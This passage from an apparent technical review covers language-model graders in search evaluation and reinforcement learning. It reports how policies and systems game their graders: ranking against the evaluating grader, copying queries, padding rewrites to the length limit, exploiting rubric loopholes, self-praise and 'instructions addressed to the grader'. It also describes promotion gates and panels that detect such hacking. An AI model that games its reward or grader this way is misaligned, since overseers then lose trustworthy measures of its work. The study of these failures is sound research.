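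|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command-R+ | 49% | 60% | 84% | 70% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66% | 75% | 61% | 50% |
| Llama 3 70B | 66% | 69% | 63% | 59% |
| GPT-4 | 73% | 78% | 53% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 79% | 79% | 32% | 38% |

The explanation seems to help mainly by bringing lenient models closer to the assessors' 33%, which would explain why GPT-4o didn't improve. The second prompt also included instructions to act as an expert and use common sense, which may account for some of the improvement. A newer model that reasons before it answers may gain even less.

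Studies of models that grade answers had similar results. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, found that models did slightly worse on average when asked for the verdict before the explanation, especially small models. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that removing the explanation made most judgments less consistent with one another.

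#### When the comment and the grade disagree

A grader's comment may not match its grade, even when the grade is accurate. Biskupski and Kleber inspected a sample of explanations from three models and found that up to 98% of those from GPT-4o and QwQ 32B were high quality, compared with 80% to 86% of those from Qwen2.5 7B. The smaller model's explanations were often too general or didn't match its verdict.

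Stronger models can also give scores that contradict their written feedback. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) compares model and expert scores for students' mathematics. In two of the cases it describes, the model named the student's main mistake and still gave too high a score. A document grader could likewise write "covers raw rice, not cooked" and give the page a 3. An agent that read the comment would try a different search, but a policy trained on the grade would learn to repeat the search that found the page.

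A second model can look for such contradictions. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) includes a prompt that tells a model to mark a comment as inconsistent if it contradicts the verdict, doesn't justify it or is too vague to support it. The second model should only flag a mismatch for a person to review, rather than correct the verdict. When Biskupski and Kleber had models review and correct their own verdicts, nearly all combinations of model and prompt became less accurate.

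A grade and its comment can be consistent but both wrong, for example if a grader gives the echo page a 3 and comments that it "directly addresses how long cooked rice keeps in a fridge". Even a correct grade can have a bad reason behind it. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) had models mark the useful parts of relevant Wikipedia articles and found that the models' selections often differed from people's.

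A matching comment may also have had no influence on the grade. One way to test this is to correct the fault named in the comment and grade the page again. If the raw-rice page got a 1 because it "covers raw rice, not cooked", adding a sentence with the storage time for cooked rice should raise the grade. If the grade stays at 1, the real reason is probably missing from the comment.

### What can go wrong

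**A wrong comment can misdirect the next search.** Suppose the grader rejects the storage guide because it "doesn't mention brown rice". The agent then searches for "brown rice storage time" and finds the raw-rice page. In *Critic-R*, the agent keeps only the documents from the last round, so it would also lose the storage guide. This example is an inference from how the method works, but faulty comments are common on hard tasks. Zhang and colleagues judged only 60% of their detailed comments valid on problems that a trained model kept failing.

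Those comments still led to a correct solution for 55% of the problems, compared with 7% when the only feedback was "incorrect". Bad comments did limited harm because the correct answers were known, so training could reinforce the second attempts that worked. A search agent in use has no known answers to check against, so it would be safer for it to keep the documents from both searches and compare them.

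**A comment can give away the rubric.** If the comment is "does not state how long cooked rice keeps in a fridge and is not mainly about storing it", the policy may copy those words into its next query, which could favour pages like the echo page. Nobody has demonstrated this with document graders, but Luo and colleagues observed a related effect in mathematics. When favourable comments praised conciseness, the policy wrote shorter and shorter answers, which earned more of the same praise, and training became unstable. Removing comments about length solved the problem. The equivalent for document grading would be to describe the fault in plain words ("this is about raw rice") without using the rubric's phrases.

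**A fluent reason can mislead whoever reads the log.** An engineer who sees a 3 for the echo page might open the page to check it, but may not bother if there is a confident sentence next to the grade. The studies above show that plausible comments can accompany wrong grades, but they don't measure how often readers are misled. A simple safeguard is to make the grader quote the sentence that answers the question and have a program check that the quotation is on the page. For the storage guide, the quotation would be "Eat it within three to four days." The echo page has no such sentence, so the grader would have to invent one, which the program would catch, or quote one that plainly gives no storage time.

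## Search systems optimised against their own grader

A search system can exploit a grader without any training by running the grader on its candidate documents and ranking them by grade. If the same grader then scores the system, the evaluation is circular, because it mostly measures whether the grader's grades are consistent.

### Two demonstrations at TREC 2024

One team at TREC's 2024 track set out to show that this works. Clarke and Dietz describe how the team, WaterlooClarke, built its run:

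1. It merged the top 20 documents from 15 ordinary search runs.
2. GPT-4o graded the merged documents with the prompt that Faggioli and colleagues had published in 2023.
3. GPT-4o then compared the passages with the best grades in pairs.
4. The team ranked passages by these comparisons, and used the grades and then the original ranks to break ties.

This run, mentioned earlier, came fifth under UMBRELA's grades but 28th under human ones. The team used the same model as UMBRELA but a different prompt, so keeping UMBRELA's prompt secret would not have prevented the gap.

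Using a language model to rank doesn't always produce such a gap. The same team entered another run that only re-ranked the organisers' baseline with a language model. Re-ranking raised the baseline from seventh to third under UMBRELA's grades, and from ninth to fourth under human grades.

Clarke and Dietz also simulated what would happen if everyone ranked with the official grader. They sorted the documents in every submitted run by the grades UMBRELA had already given them, and left tied documents in their original order. Then they scored the new runs twice, with UMBRELA's grades and with human ones. The table shows how well the two rankings of systems agreed:

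| Best systems by human grades | Tau, original runs | Tau, re-ranked runs |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 10 | not reported | 0.38 |
| Top 5 | not reported | −0.40 |

Among the top 60 systems, the share of pairs whose order differed between UMBRELA's grades and human grades rose from 8% to 18%. Twelve systems now scored an NDCG above 0.95 by UMBRELA's grades, but only 0.68 to 0.72 by human grades.

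The negative tau is weaker evidence than it looks. Five systems make only ten pairs, and the two rankings put three of them in the same order and seven in the opposite order. A random ranking would do at least that badly 24% of the time. Re-ranking also makes the systems more alike, and 27 topics may be too few for even the human grades to separate them. The inflated scores are stronger evidence. A developer who saw 0.95 would conclude that there was almost nothing left to improve, but the human grades show plenty of room.

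### A useful component but an invalid measure

Re-ranking the runs with UMBRELA also consistently improved their scores under human grading. The earlier example of 100 documents shows how this improvement can occur alongside inflated scores. Human grades averaged 0.9 across all 100 documents, but 2.25 across the 16 that the grader gave a 3. A system that moves those 16 to the top gives its users much better results.

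The grader's scores can't measure how good the new results are, because the top 16 already average 3, the maximum. If another system found 16 documents that all deserved a 3, and the grader scored them correctly, the two systems would tie, although human grades would average 2.25 for the first and 3 for the second. Once every system sorts its documents by the grader's scores, those scores can only distinguish systems by which documents they found, not by how well they ordered them.

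Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, compare optimising a search system against its own grader to an evaluation based on BM25, a standard formula for keyword search. If BM25's top ten documents counted as relevant by definition, BM25 would get a perfect score, and nobody would accept the result. They also quote a warning by Ian Soboroff of NIST that a model that writes the reference labels sets a ceiling on measured performance. A system that ranks documents better than the grader loses points wherever the two differ.

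### Higher scores for model-based rankers

Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, ran into this ceiling in an experiment at Google DeepMind. They took the top 100 keyword-search results for questions from the 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning tracks and re-ranked them in several ways. Some rankings came from language models. The researchers made others from the human labels, including one in perfect order. Gemini models then graded the documents with UMBRELA's prompt. These are some of the NDCG@10 scores:

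| Ranking | Human, 2019 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, 2019 | Human, 2020 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 0.506 | 0.712 | 0.483 | 0.719 |
| RankT5, a trained re-ranker | 0.731 | 0.916 | 0.696 | 0.899 |
| Paired comparisons by FLAN-UL2 | 0.734 | 0.928 | 0.718 | 0.917 |
| Paired comparisons by Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.747 | 0.947 | 0.699 | 0.933 |
| Perfect order by human labels | 0.892 | 0.864 | 0.871 | 0.824 |

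When Gemini 1.5 Pro did the grading, all seven model-based rankings in the experiment scored higher than the perfect ranking in both years. The most likely cause is that the rankers and the grader share some errors. If both overrate pages that repeat the question, the ranker moves those pages up and the grader gives the ranking a higher score. Leniency alone can't explain the result, because a lenient grader would also raise the perfect ranking's score.

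The human labels could also be wrong where the models agree with each other. Balog and colleagues treat the labels as the truth, so their experiment can't rule this out, but a second set of human labels could.

A preference for machine-written text doesn't seem to explain the bias. Balog and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrite the passages in a sample of 4,000 question-passage pairs, and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the rewritten versions slightly lower grades overall. Replacing the passages in the perfect ranking with rewritten ones didn't significantly change that ranking's score.

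*Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* uses eight re-rankers as graders. They gave yes/no labels, and matched or beat UMBRELA in about 40% to 50% of comparisons with human labels and rankings. This supports the view that grading and ranking are the same task. But each re-ranker tended to give its own ranking the highest score, followed by those of other models in its family. For example, the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of RankLLaMA each scored their own ranking highest and the other's second.

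The method almost guarantees that a re-ranker will prefer its own rankings, because it sorts documents by a score and then labels everything above a cut-off as relevant, which puts all its "relevant" documents at the top. A preference for re-rankers from the same family is more informative because the method doesn't guarantee it. Two of the three families also rated each other well above the third, Rank1, which reasons before it scores. Rank1's rankings also scored lower than the others under human labels, but by a smaller margin, and assessors had never judged many of the documents that Rank1 ranked highly.

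### Keeping the grader out of the system

The main rule in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* is not to evaluate a system with a grader that the system may contain, or with a close relative of that grader. This is hard to enforce, since a developer may train on labels from the same model without knowing that the evaluators use it. Dietz and colleagues therefore suggest some further guardrails:

- Reserve one family of models for evaluation and keep it out of the systems.
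- Let several models vote, and leave out the vote of any model related to the system.
- Don't tell developers which model and prompt will grade their runs.
- Have people grade some results from systems that use a model grader, and check whether the two rankings of systems still agree.

Reserving a model family is probably the easiest defence to arrange. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026), a method for evaluating written reports, relies on this defence and pairs Claude with Llama. The protection is only partial, because even unrelated models tend to make the same mistakes.

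Voting has the same limit. An entry in NIST's *TREC 2025 Proceedings* (2025) describes a majority vote over several variants of UMBRELA, which the organisers of the retrieval-augmented generation track submitted to a relevance judgment subtask. Variants of one grader probably share more errors than unrelated graders would.

How much a system can raise its score by exploiting a grader depends on which parts of the grader leak. In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) studied systems that write reports with citations, so their evidence is about generated text rather than retrieved documents. A Llama model graded the reports by checking whether they covered a secret list of facts and whether the citations supported each sentence. When the report writer ran the grader's own citation check and discarded the sentences that failed, its citation score rose by 18% to 20%. When it also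 had the list of facts, it scored 0.97 to 0.99 on every measure.

The citation check was also useful. One of the researchers found the citations in a filtered report more faithful. But with the filter in use, the automatic scores barely distinguished one method from another. In a 2025 TREC track with automatic grading, every version with the filter scored between 0.97 and 0.99 for citation support. In another track, where people checked the citations, the team's methods scored between 0.59 and 0.80. The tasks differed, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable.

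#### The case for automatic assessment

Some arguments in Upadhyay and colleagues' study, which predates this criticism, still stand. Letting assessors see or filter the model's grades didn't bring the ranking of systems any closer to the fully manual ranking, which suggests that the extra human work added little. And when the assessor and the model disagree, the assessor is sometimes wrong, as with the query about cancer rates.

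*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) provides similar evidence from a different task, judging whether cited documents support an answer. GPT-4o and the original human judges gave the same label in 56% of cases. When another person reviewed the disagreements without bias towards either side, their labels were closer to GPT-4o's than to the original judge's. Differences between human and automatic scores are therefore not always due to model errors.

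Automatic grades are also cheaper, and in 2024 they covered more than ten times as many topics as the fully manual ones. More topics and faster results may justify some bias for a company that wants to test many small changes before trying the best ones on real users.

None of this justifies circular evaluation. The high correlations come from runs that mostly did not contain a model grader, and a person's errors are at least unlikely to match those of the system under test. The two sides also disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Nick Craswell of Microsoft co-wrote both Upadhyay and colleagues' study and *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, which accepts automatic grades for systems that don't use the grader. That condition seems right, as long as somebody checks whether the systems meet it.

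### What a trained query writer controls

Re-ranking exploits a grader by sorting documents. A policy that writes search queries can't sort or edit documents, but it can still affect their grades through the query it writes. The query determines which documents the search engine returns, and in some designs the grader also reads the query in place of the user's question.

Grading against the policy's own query is unsafe even if the grader never makes a mistake. Suppose a user asks how long cooked rice keeps in a fridge, and the policy tries three queries:

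| Query | Page it finds | Correct grade for the query | Correct grade for the user's question |
|---|---|---|---|
| how long to store leftover cooked rice | Storage guide | 3 | 3 |
| how long does uncooked brown rice keep in the fridge | Raw-rice page | 3 | 1 |
| how many minutes to simmer rice | Recipe | 3 | 1 |

All three queries earn the top reward, although only one helps the user. The policy can therefore raise its reward by replacing hard questions with easy ones. If the grader receives the user's original question instead, the last two queries earn only a 1, so training will favour the one that helps.

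Grading each page against the original question can be too strict when a search takes several steps. In the earlier example about the film *An Annapolis Story*, the agent needs the cast list before it can look up birth dates, but a grader given only the original question might score the cast list 1. A better prompt would include the original question, the evidence so far and the current query, and instruct the grader to judge whether the page brings the agent closer to answering the original question. The query would provide context for why the agent retrieved the page, while the original question would remain the standard for grading it.

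#### The shortcuts that remain

With the original question in the prompt, the policy can only influence its grades through the choice of documents. The errors that Yu and colleagues and others found on fixed sets of passages suggest what it might learn:

- It could quote the question in full and add filler such as "many people wonder", which would find pages like the echo page.
- It could add "complete guide" to every query to find longer pages, since graders gave passages lower grades after a rewrite had shortened them.
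- It could add "official advice" to find pages that look trustworthy, which UMBRELA's prompt tells the model to consider, whether or not they answer the question.
- It could add phrases that are common on pages whose authors wrote them to influence graders, if the collection contains any.

These are predictions based on how graders behave, not observations of trained policies. Some of the habits might be harmless, since longer pages sometimes contain more of the answer.

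A policy is likely to learn to exploit its grader's systematic errors but not the random ones, which average out over many questions. Suppose the policy gets longer pages by adding "complete guide" to its queries for 1,000 questions, and the grader overrates longer pages by 0.1 of a grade. If each grade also has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.45, the 0.1 gain is about seven times the standard deviation of the random error in the average grade. A bias too small to notice in a single grade can therefore still affect what the policy learns.

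### Copied queries in SAGE

Even a reward based on human labels for the original question can teach a model an unhelpful habit. *SAGE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reproduced DeepRetrieval and DMQR-RAG, two earlier ways of teaching a model to rewrite queries. The reward was NDCG@10, calculated from the dataset's labels, so no model graded the documents. The agents learned to copy the user's query word for word.

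Copying the original query was a safe choice because the search engine already handled the original queries well. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from more than one page, the original queries scored 0.663, while rewrites by the untrained 4-billion-parameter model averaged 0.637. Training could therefore raise the average reward just by teaching the model to copy. After training with DeepRetrieval, the score was 0.668, only 0.005 higher than with the original queries.

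Wang and colleagues suspect two further causes. One of the earlier methods told the model to keep the query if it couldn't find a better one. Many search engines have also been trained on these benchmarks, so even sensible rewording can lower the score.

They changed the prompt to encourage new wordings, and then also subtracted a small penalty from the reward whenever the output was identical to the input:

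| Version of SAGE on HotpotQA | NDCG@10 | Queries changed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt that allows copying | 0.671 | 50.9% |
| Prompt that encourages changes | 0.694 | 95.1% |
| The same prompt with a penalty of 0.02 | 0.692 | 99.8% |

The new prompt accounts for the whole improvement. The penalty nearly eliminated copying but lowered the score slightly, probably because some queries were already as good as they could be. The penalty also applies only to exact copies, so a policy could avoid it by adding a question mark.

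Wang and colleagues call the copying reward hacking, but this stretches the term. The copied queries did find good documents, so their reward was accurate. The policy had converged on a safe option before it found a better one. When training with a document grader, it is worth scoring the user's unchanged query as a baseline, because otherwise a rising reward may only mean that the policy has stopped making queries worse.

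### Long queries in CoRe

Training a query rewriter at TikTok exposed a flaw in its reward. *CoRe* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that rewrites the queries people enter just after watching a video. It uses the query and information about the video to write a version that should make the user's intent clearer.

The scorer is the relevance model that TikTok already used to rank videos. It gives each pair of query and video a score between 0 and 1, without using a written rubric or producing comments. The case is therefore evidence about optimising queries against an automatic score, not about how prompted graders behave.

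For each rewrite, the software calculates three averages of the relevance scores:

- P, for videos that users had tended to click on
- N, for videos that users had seen but tended to ignore
- R, for five random videos.

The basic reward is:

reward = (P^1.1 / N) × (P / R)^0.05

The videos are fixed before the policy writes anything, so the policy controls only the text they are scored against. The rice example showed the risk of this arrangement, but here past clicks keep the policy from simply choosing an easier query. A vague rewrite that raised every video's score by the same proportion would gain little, because N and R would rise along with P. A rewrite that raises P by 10% and leaves N and R unchanged increases the reward by about 12%.

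During a pilot, the rewrites grew longer from week to week while the reward kept improving. Wen and colleagues traced this to two features of the scoring:

- The relevance model slightly favoured videos that shared words with the query. The policy learned to add phrases that covered several possible intents, such as "rice storage, reheating rice, fried rice ideas" for a search about rice. The clicked videos usually covered more intents than the ignored ones, so the extra words raised P more than N.
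- The software cut every rewrite off at 30 tokens (words or word fragments) before scoring it. A rewrite that ran into this limit was scored on its first 30 tokens and lost nothing for being unfinished.

#### The penalty

Wen and colleagues added two factors to the reward:

new reward = basic reward × min(25 / length, 1)^0.05 × 0.98 if the limit cut the rewrite off

For a rewrite of 30 tokens that hit the limit, the factors are 0.991 and 0.98, so it loses about 3% of its reward. This is a mild penalty, but training compares the best and worst of 30 rewrites for the same search, so it can change which ones the policy learns to prefer. To test it, they trained two versions on the same week of data:

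| Measure | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 27.6 | 22.9 |
| Share of rewrites cut off | 82% | 38% |
| Average score of clicked videos (P) | 0.374 | 0.394 |
| Full reward | 1.334 | 1.352 |

The rise in the full reward is hard to interpret because the formula includes the penalty, which favours shorter rewrites by design. P excludes the penalty and also rose, by 5%, so the relevance model scored the shorter rewrites higher too. This suggests that the policy's earlier rewrites had grown longer than the length that scored best. More than a third of the rewrites still reached the limit.

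#### The promotion gate

TikTok retrains the rewriter every week, and an automatic gate decides whether the new version replaces the old one. The software compares both on data from the following week. The new version must improve on three measures taken from the reward: the full reward, P, and P divided by R. Four other measures must also stay within set limits:

- the average length of the rewrites
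- the share that the length limit cuts off
- how evenly the model spreads its probability over the ten likeliest next tokens
- how improbable the model finds its own rewrites on average.

Over five months, the gate accepted 16 of 20 new versions. It rejected one because the main reward had fallen, and three only because of the other four measures. In those three cases the reward was roughly flat and the problem didn't return the following week, so they look more like ordinary drift than reward hacking. The pilot is stronger evidence for watching such measures, because length and cut-offs revealed a problem there while the reward was still improving.

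The gate can miss an exploit that none of the seven measures detects. For example, a 20-token rewrite that listed popular keywords might pass all seven. People take no part in the weekly decision, although in separate live tests users changed their queries less often with the rewriter in place.

TikTok also limits the damage from a bad rewrite by still scoring videos against the user's original query and adding the rewrite's scores to the ranking as an extra signal. When Wen and colleagues replaced the original score with the rewrite's at the final ranking stage, some measures of engagement improved. But more unsafe videos got through, and results were worse for searches where the rewriter had misread the user's intent, because the ranking no longer reflected what the user had typed.

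## Training experiments with rubric graders

The clearest evidence of how policies exploit prompted graders comes from experiments that train models to write answers rather than search queries. The grader reads an answer instead of a retrieved page, but the rest of the training loop is the same.

If the grader accepts a vague sentence in an answer as meeting a criterion, it will probably accept the same sentence on a web page. But a search policy may learn to exploit these errors at a different speed. A policy that writes answers can produce any text that fools the grader, whereas a search policy can only find pages that already exist and has to learn which queries return them. The percentages below are therefore a poor guide to search agents, but the causes of failure are probably similar.

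### A weak and a strong grader

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and science questions. Each question had its own list of yes/no criteria, and the reward was the weighted share of them that the grader marked as met.

The model's two training runs in each subject, medicine and science, differed only in the grader. The weak grader was GPT-4o-mini and the strong one was the open model GPT-OSS-120B. On answers from the untrained model, GPT-4o-mini's grades matched those of stronger models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B's grades matched on 92% in both subjects.

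To check whether the policy's answers merited their rewards, the researchers used a reference panel of three stronger graders that took no part in training: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Every 25 training steps, the panel regraded the policy's answers to 300 test questions in each subject.

#### The exploitation rate

A rising reward can mean better answers, more grading errors or both. The exploitation rate looks only at what the policy has gained since the last check:

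exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

A criterion is newly credited if the training grader marks it as met now but didn't at the previous check. Here is an example for one answer to the question about cooked rice:

| Criterion | Weight | Grader, last check | Grader, now | Panel judges who accept it now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
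| States how long cooked rice keeps in a fridge | 5 | Met | Met | 3 |
| Says to cool the rice quickly and seal it | 3 | Not met | Met | 0 |
| Warns against reheating it twice | 2 | Not met | Met | 1 |
| Names a source | 1 | Not met | Met | 3 |

The newly credited criteria have a total weight of 6. The three judges unanimously reject only the criterion about cooling and sealing, which has a weight of 3, so the rate is 3/6, or 50%. The warning about reheating doesn't count as an error because only two of the three judges reject it.

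These are the rates in the four training runs:

| Grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

With the weak grader, the policy's reward rose until the end of training, but the panel's scores stopped improving. In medicine, the panel's average score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed nearly the same rise in the exploitation rate under the weak grader.

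HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with doctor-written criteria, gave similar results. The untrained model scored 0.214. When trained with the weak grader, it peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. When trained with the strong grader, it reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316.

Some of the rise in the exploitation rate may occur because the rate is the share of new credits that are wrong, which goes up when correct new credits fall. Suppose the grader wrongly credits 30 new criteria between consecutive checks, while correct new credits fall from 47 to 16 because the policy is running out of things to learn. The rate rises from 39% to 65% with no increase in errors. This can't be the whole explanation, because Mahmoud and colleagues also found that the number of wrong credits increased, and the fall on HealthBench doesn't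 depend on how the rate is calculated.

The panel makes mistakes too. The researchers compared all the graders with medical experts on about 3,200 judgments, using a measure on which 100 is perfect agreement. The panel's members scored between 79.7 and 80.9, GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3, and GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training grader, scored 80.2. Since GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts about as well as the panel's members did, some of the new credits that the panel rejected may have been correct.

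The same comparison shows that testing graders on fixed answers can reveal little about how they perform in training. The weak grader was only about four points behind the strong one on the experts' labels. But by the end of training in medicine, the panel rejected 65% of the weak grader's new credits and at most 21% of the strong grader's. The main policy had only one training run for each combination of subject and grader, so the exact figures could change in a repeat.

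#### Three kinds of grader error

The four runs produced 53,447 wrong credits. GPT-5.4 described why the grader had gone wrong in each case, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three groups. The rice examples show what the same errors would look like in document grading:

| Error | Share | Example with a retrieved page |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a requirement counts as the whole | 36.0% | The criterion is "says to refrigerate leftovers and for how long". The recipe says only that leftovers can go in the fridge, but the grader credits it. |
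| Something implied counts as stated | 34.6% | The criterion is "names a source". The storage guide sounds like official advice and names nobody, but the grader credits it. |
| A loose match counts as an exact one | 29.4% | The criterion is "states how long cooked rice keeps in a fridge". The raw-rice page gives a time for uncooked rice, but the grader credits it. |

The echo page would also benefit from loose matching, in which the grader accepts text on roughly the right subject without checking for the specific claim. Loose matching accounted for 21% of all wrong credits.

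The weak grader made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same and barely changed during training. A better model therefore seems to make the same kinds of mistakes less often, so a team can look for them in any grader.

Clearer instructions may not be enough to prevent them. The prompt already told both graders to mark a criterion as met only if the text satisfied every part of it. Grading each criterion in a separate call, an approach that Liao and colleagues' results on long rule lists would suggest, changed agreement with the medical experts by less than 1.5 points.

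### When the rubric leaves something out

A grader can apply every criterion correctly and still reward worse answers if the rubric doesn't cover everything that matters. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this by having the panel compare the original model with the one trained under the strong grader in medicine. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it judged without them.

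The judges without rubrics also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely cause is an imbalance in the rubrics. About 90% of their weight went to criteria that reward an answer for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% went to criteria that check for errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of inclusion criteria the policy met rose from 28% to 43%, while its score on the error criteria fell from 52% to 50%.

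The average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800, since writing more is the easiest way to include more. The longer answers contained more false claims, mainly because they made more claims overall.

This evidence is limited because the judges without rubrics were still told to rate conciseness and relevance, and to score a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. Judges with a more neutral prompt might have objected less to the trained model. The comparison also involved no human readers.

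With the same rubrics, the overall rating fell less after training with a stronger grader. In medicine, it fell 2.26 points with the weak grader and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell 1.65 points with the weak grader and 0.31 with the strong one.

A search policy can look for long pages, even though it can't make a page longer. Under the weighted rubric for the rice question, the storage guide scores 7/8 because it names no source. A long article about rice would score 8/8 if it gave the storage time, some storage tips and a source, even if it buried them among recipes and repeated a myth about reheating. The rubric has no criterion that penalizes either fault.

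### Adding a known bias

Real graders have many biases at once, so it is hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting or when it began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by adding a bias of their own:

reward = clean score + 0.5 × bonus

One grader applies the rubric to produce the clean score. A second grader checks for a single feature and sets the bonus to 1 if the answer has it and 0 if not. The clean score may have hidden biases too, but it includes no bonus for that feature. If the full reward rises while the clean score stays flat or falls, the policy is exploiting the bonus.

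The researchers tested four features: certain words, warm closing phrases, praise for the answer itself and a fixed layout. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to follow instructions (VerInstruct) and answer medical questions (HealthBench). Hacking appeared in six of the eight combinations of feature and task.

They counted hacking as having begun when two averages had passed set thresholds. One was the gap between the full reward and the clean score, and the other was the share of top-scoring answers with the feature. Since the bonus adds 0.5, an average gap of 0.10 means that 20% of all answers have the feature. The start date depends on the thresholds, so they tried 12 combinations and took the most common result:

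| Task | Feature | Step at which hacking began | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Warm closing phrases | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 91 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed layout | 301 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio shows whether a feature tended to accompany good answers during the first 60 steps, before any hacking had begun:

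odds ratio = odds that a good answer has the feature / odds that a poor answer has it

If 20% of good answers and 10% of poor ones have the feature, the odds are 0.25 and 0.11, and the odds ratio is 2.25. A ratio of 1 means the feature is equally common in both, and a lower ratio means it is more common in poor answers.

The policy took longest to exploit self-praise, which had the lowest ratios. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on good answers also reinforces whatever else those answers contain, so a feature that often appears in them spreads early, while one that appears mostly in poor answers takes longer because those answers have low clean scores.

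*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows that, in a toy version of GRPO, an unrewarded trait became more common when it tended to accompany good actions and less common when it tended to accompany bad ones. If none of the attempts had the trait, training couldn't change how common it was.

Six runs are too few to establish the explanation, and the order in which hacking began doesn't fit it perfectly. The chosen words had a higher ratio on VerInstruct than on HealthBench, but hacking began later on VerInstruct. How common a feature is at the start of training could also matter. The researchers suspect that hacking did not appear in the other two combinations because the model rarely produced those features.

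Once hacking had begun, most of the features spread quickly. The fixed layout was the exception, probably because it was hard to write. When the researchers asked the untrained model to use the layout, it succeeded 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

The hacking also lowered scores on separate tests of the skills that the training was supposed to improve:

| Training | HealthBench score | IFBench score (following instructions) |
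|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8 | 31.7 |
| Clean score only | 47.4 | 33.3 |
| With a bonus for certain words | 44.4 | 27.3 |
| With a bonus for self-praise | 36.1 | 23.7 |
| With a bonus for warm closing phrases | 43.2 | – |
| With a bonus for a fixed layout | – | 27.3 |

Scores on Arena-Hard, a general test in which a language model compares answers, often fell little or not at all. Wang and colleagues suspect that this judge also gives higher scores for some of the same features. A check with another language model can therefore miss reward hacking if the two models share a bias.

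When a grader scores retrieved documents, its most worrying biases would be towards features that relevant pages usually have. For example, relevant pages often repeat the question's words, so a policy that is learning to search well will find more such pages anyway. If the grader overrates word matches, the policy may begin to exploit this early, and the first gains from doing so would look like ordinary progress.

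### Which loophole a policy finds first

A grader may have a serious flaw that a policy never exploits. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predict which flaw a policy will exploit first from two measurements that they make before training:

exposure = attempts per step × how often the policy produces a pattern × how often the grader wrongly accepts it

Exposure is the number of undeserved rewards that a pattern would earn in each training step if the policy stayed as it was. Here are two cases with 256 attempts per step:

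| Pattern | Policy produces it | Grader wrongly accepts it | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% of the time | 60% of the time | 3.1 |
| B | 0.5% of the time | 90% of the time | 1.2 |

The policy should exploit A first, even though B fools the grader more often. The formula that Lyu and colleagues fitted to their results predicts that this would start around step 90. B would take until around step 240 on its own, and A would probably have displaced it by then.

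Their experiment used a policy with 1.5 billion parameters and mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The grader compared each answer with the correct one rather than applying a rubric, and its verdict was the only reward. The researchers tracked 14 kinds of worthless answer, including bare punctuation, random characters, unsupported claims to be correct and instructions addressed to the grader.

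Only 19 of the original policy's roughly 175,000 responses fell into the 14 groups, so the researchers added the patterns at different rates to a short round of fine-tuning before GRPO began. Together, the patterns made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than a normal dataset would contain.

#### Results

The policy exploited its grader in 12 of the 36 main runs, which used seven graders. In all 12, the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. The pattern that the grader accepted most often came first in only six of those runs, and the pattern that the policy produced most often came first in two.

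The researchers then planted just two patterns at a time, in 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. They chose pairs for which exposure and one of its two factors alone gave different predictions. Exposure predicted the outcome correctly in all six runs. In four other runs, a fixed rule rejected one of the patterns during training. The policy found another loophole in all four, and exposure correctly predicted which one in three.

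A grader's accuracy on ordinary answers was a misleading guide to whether a policy would exploit it. Fine-tuning raised one grader's accuracy from 93.3% to 97.9%. In training on hard problems with the same starting policies, the policy exploited the fine-tuned grader in all three runs but the original in only one, because fine-tuning had made the grader more likely to accept some of the worthless answers.

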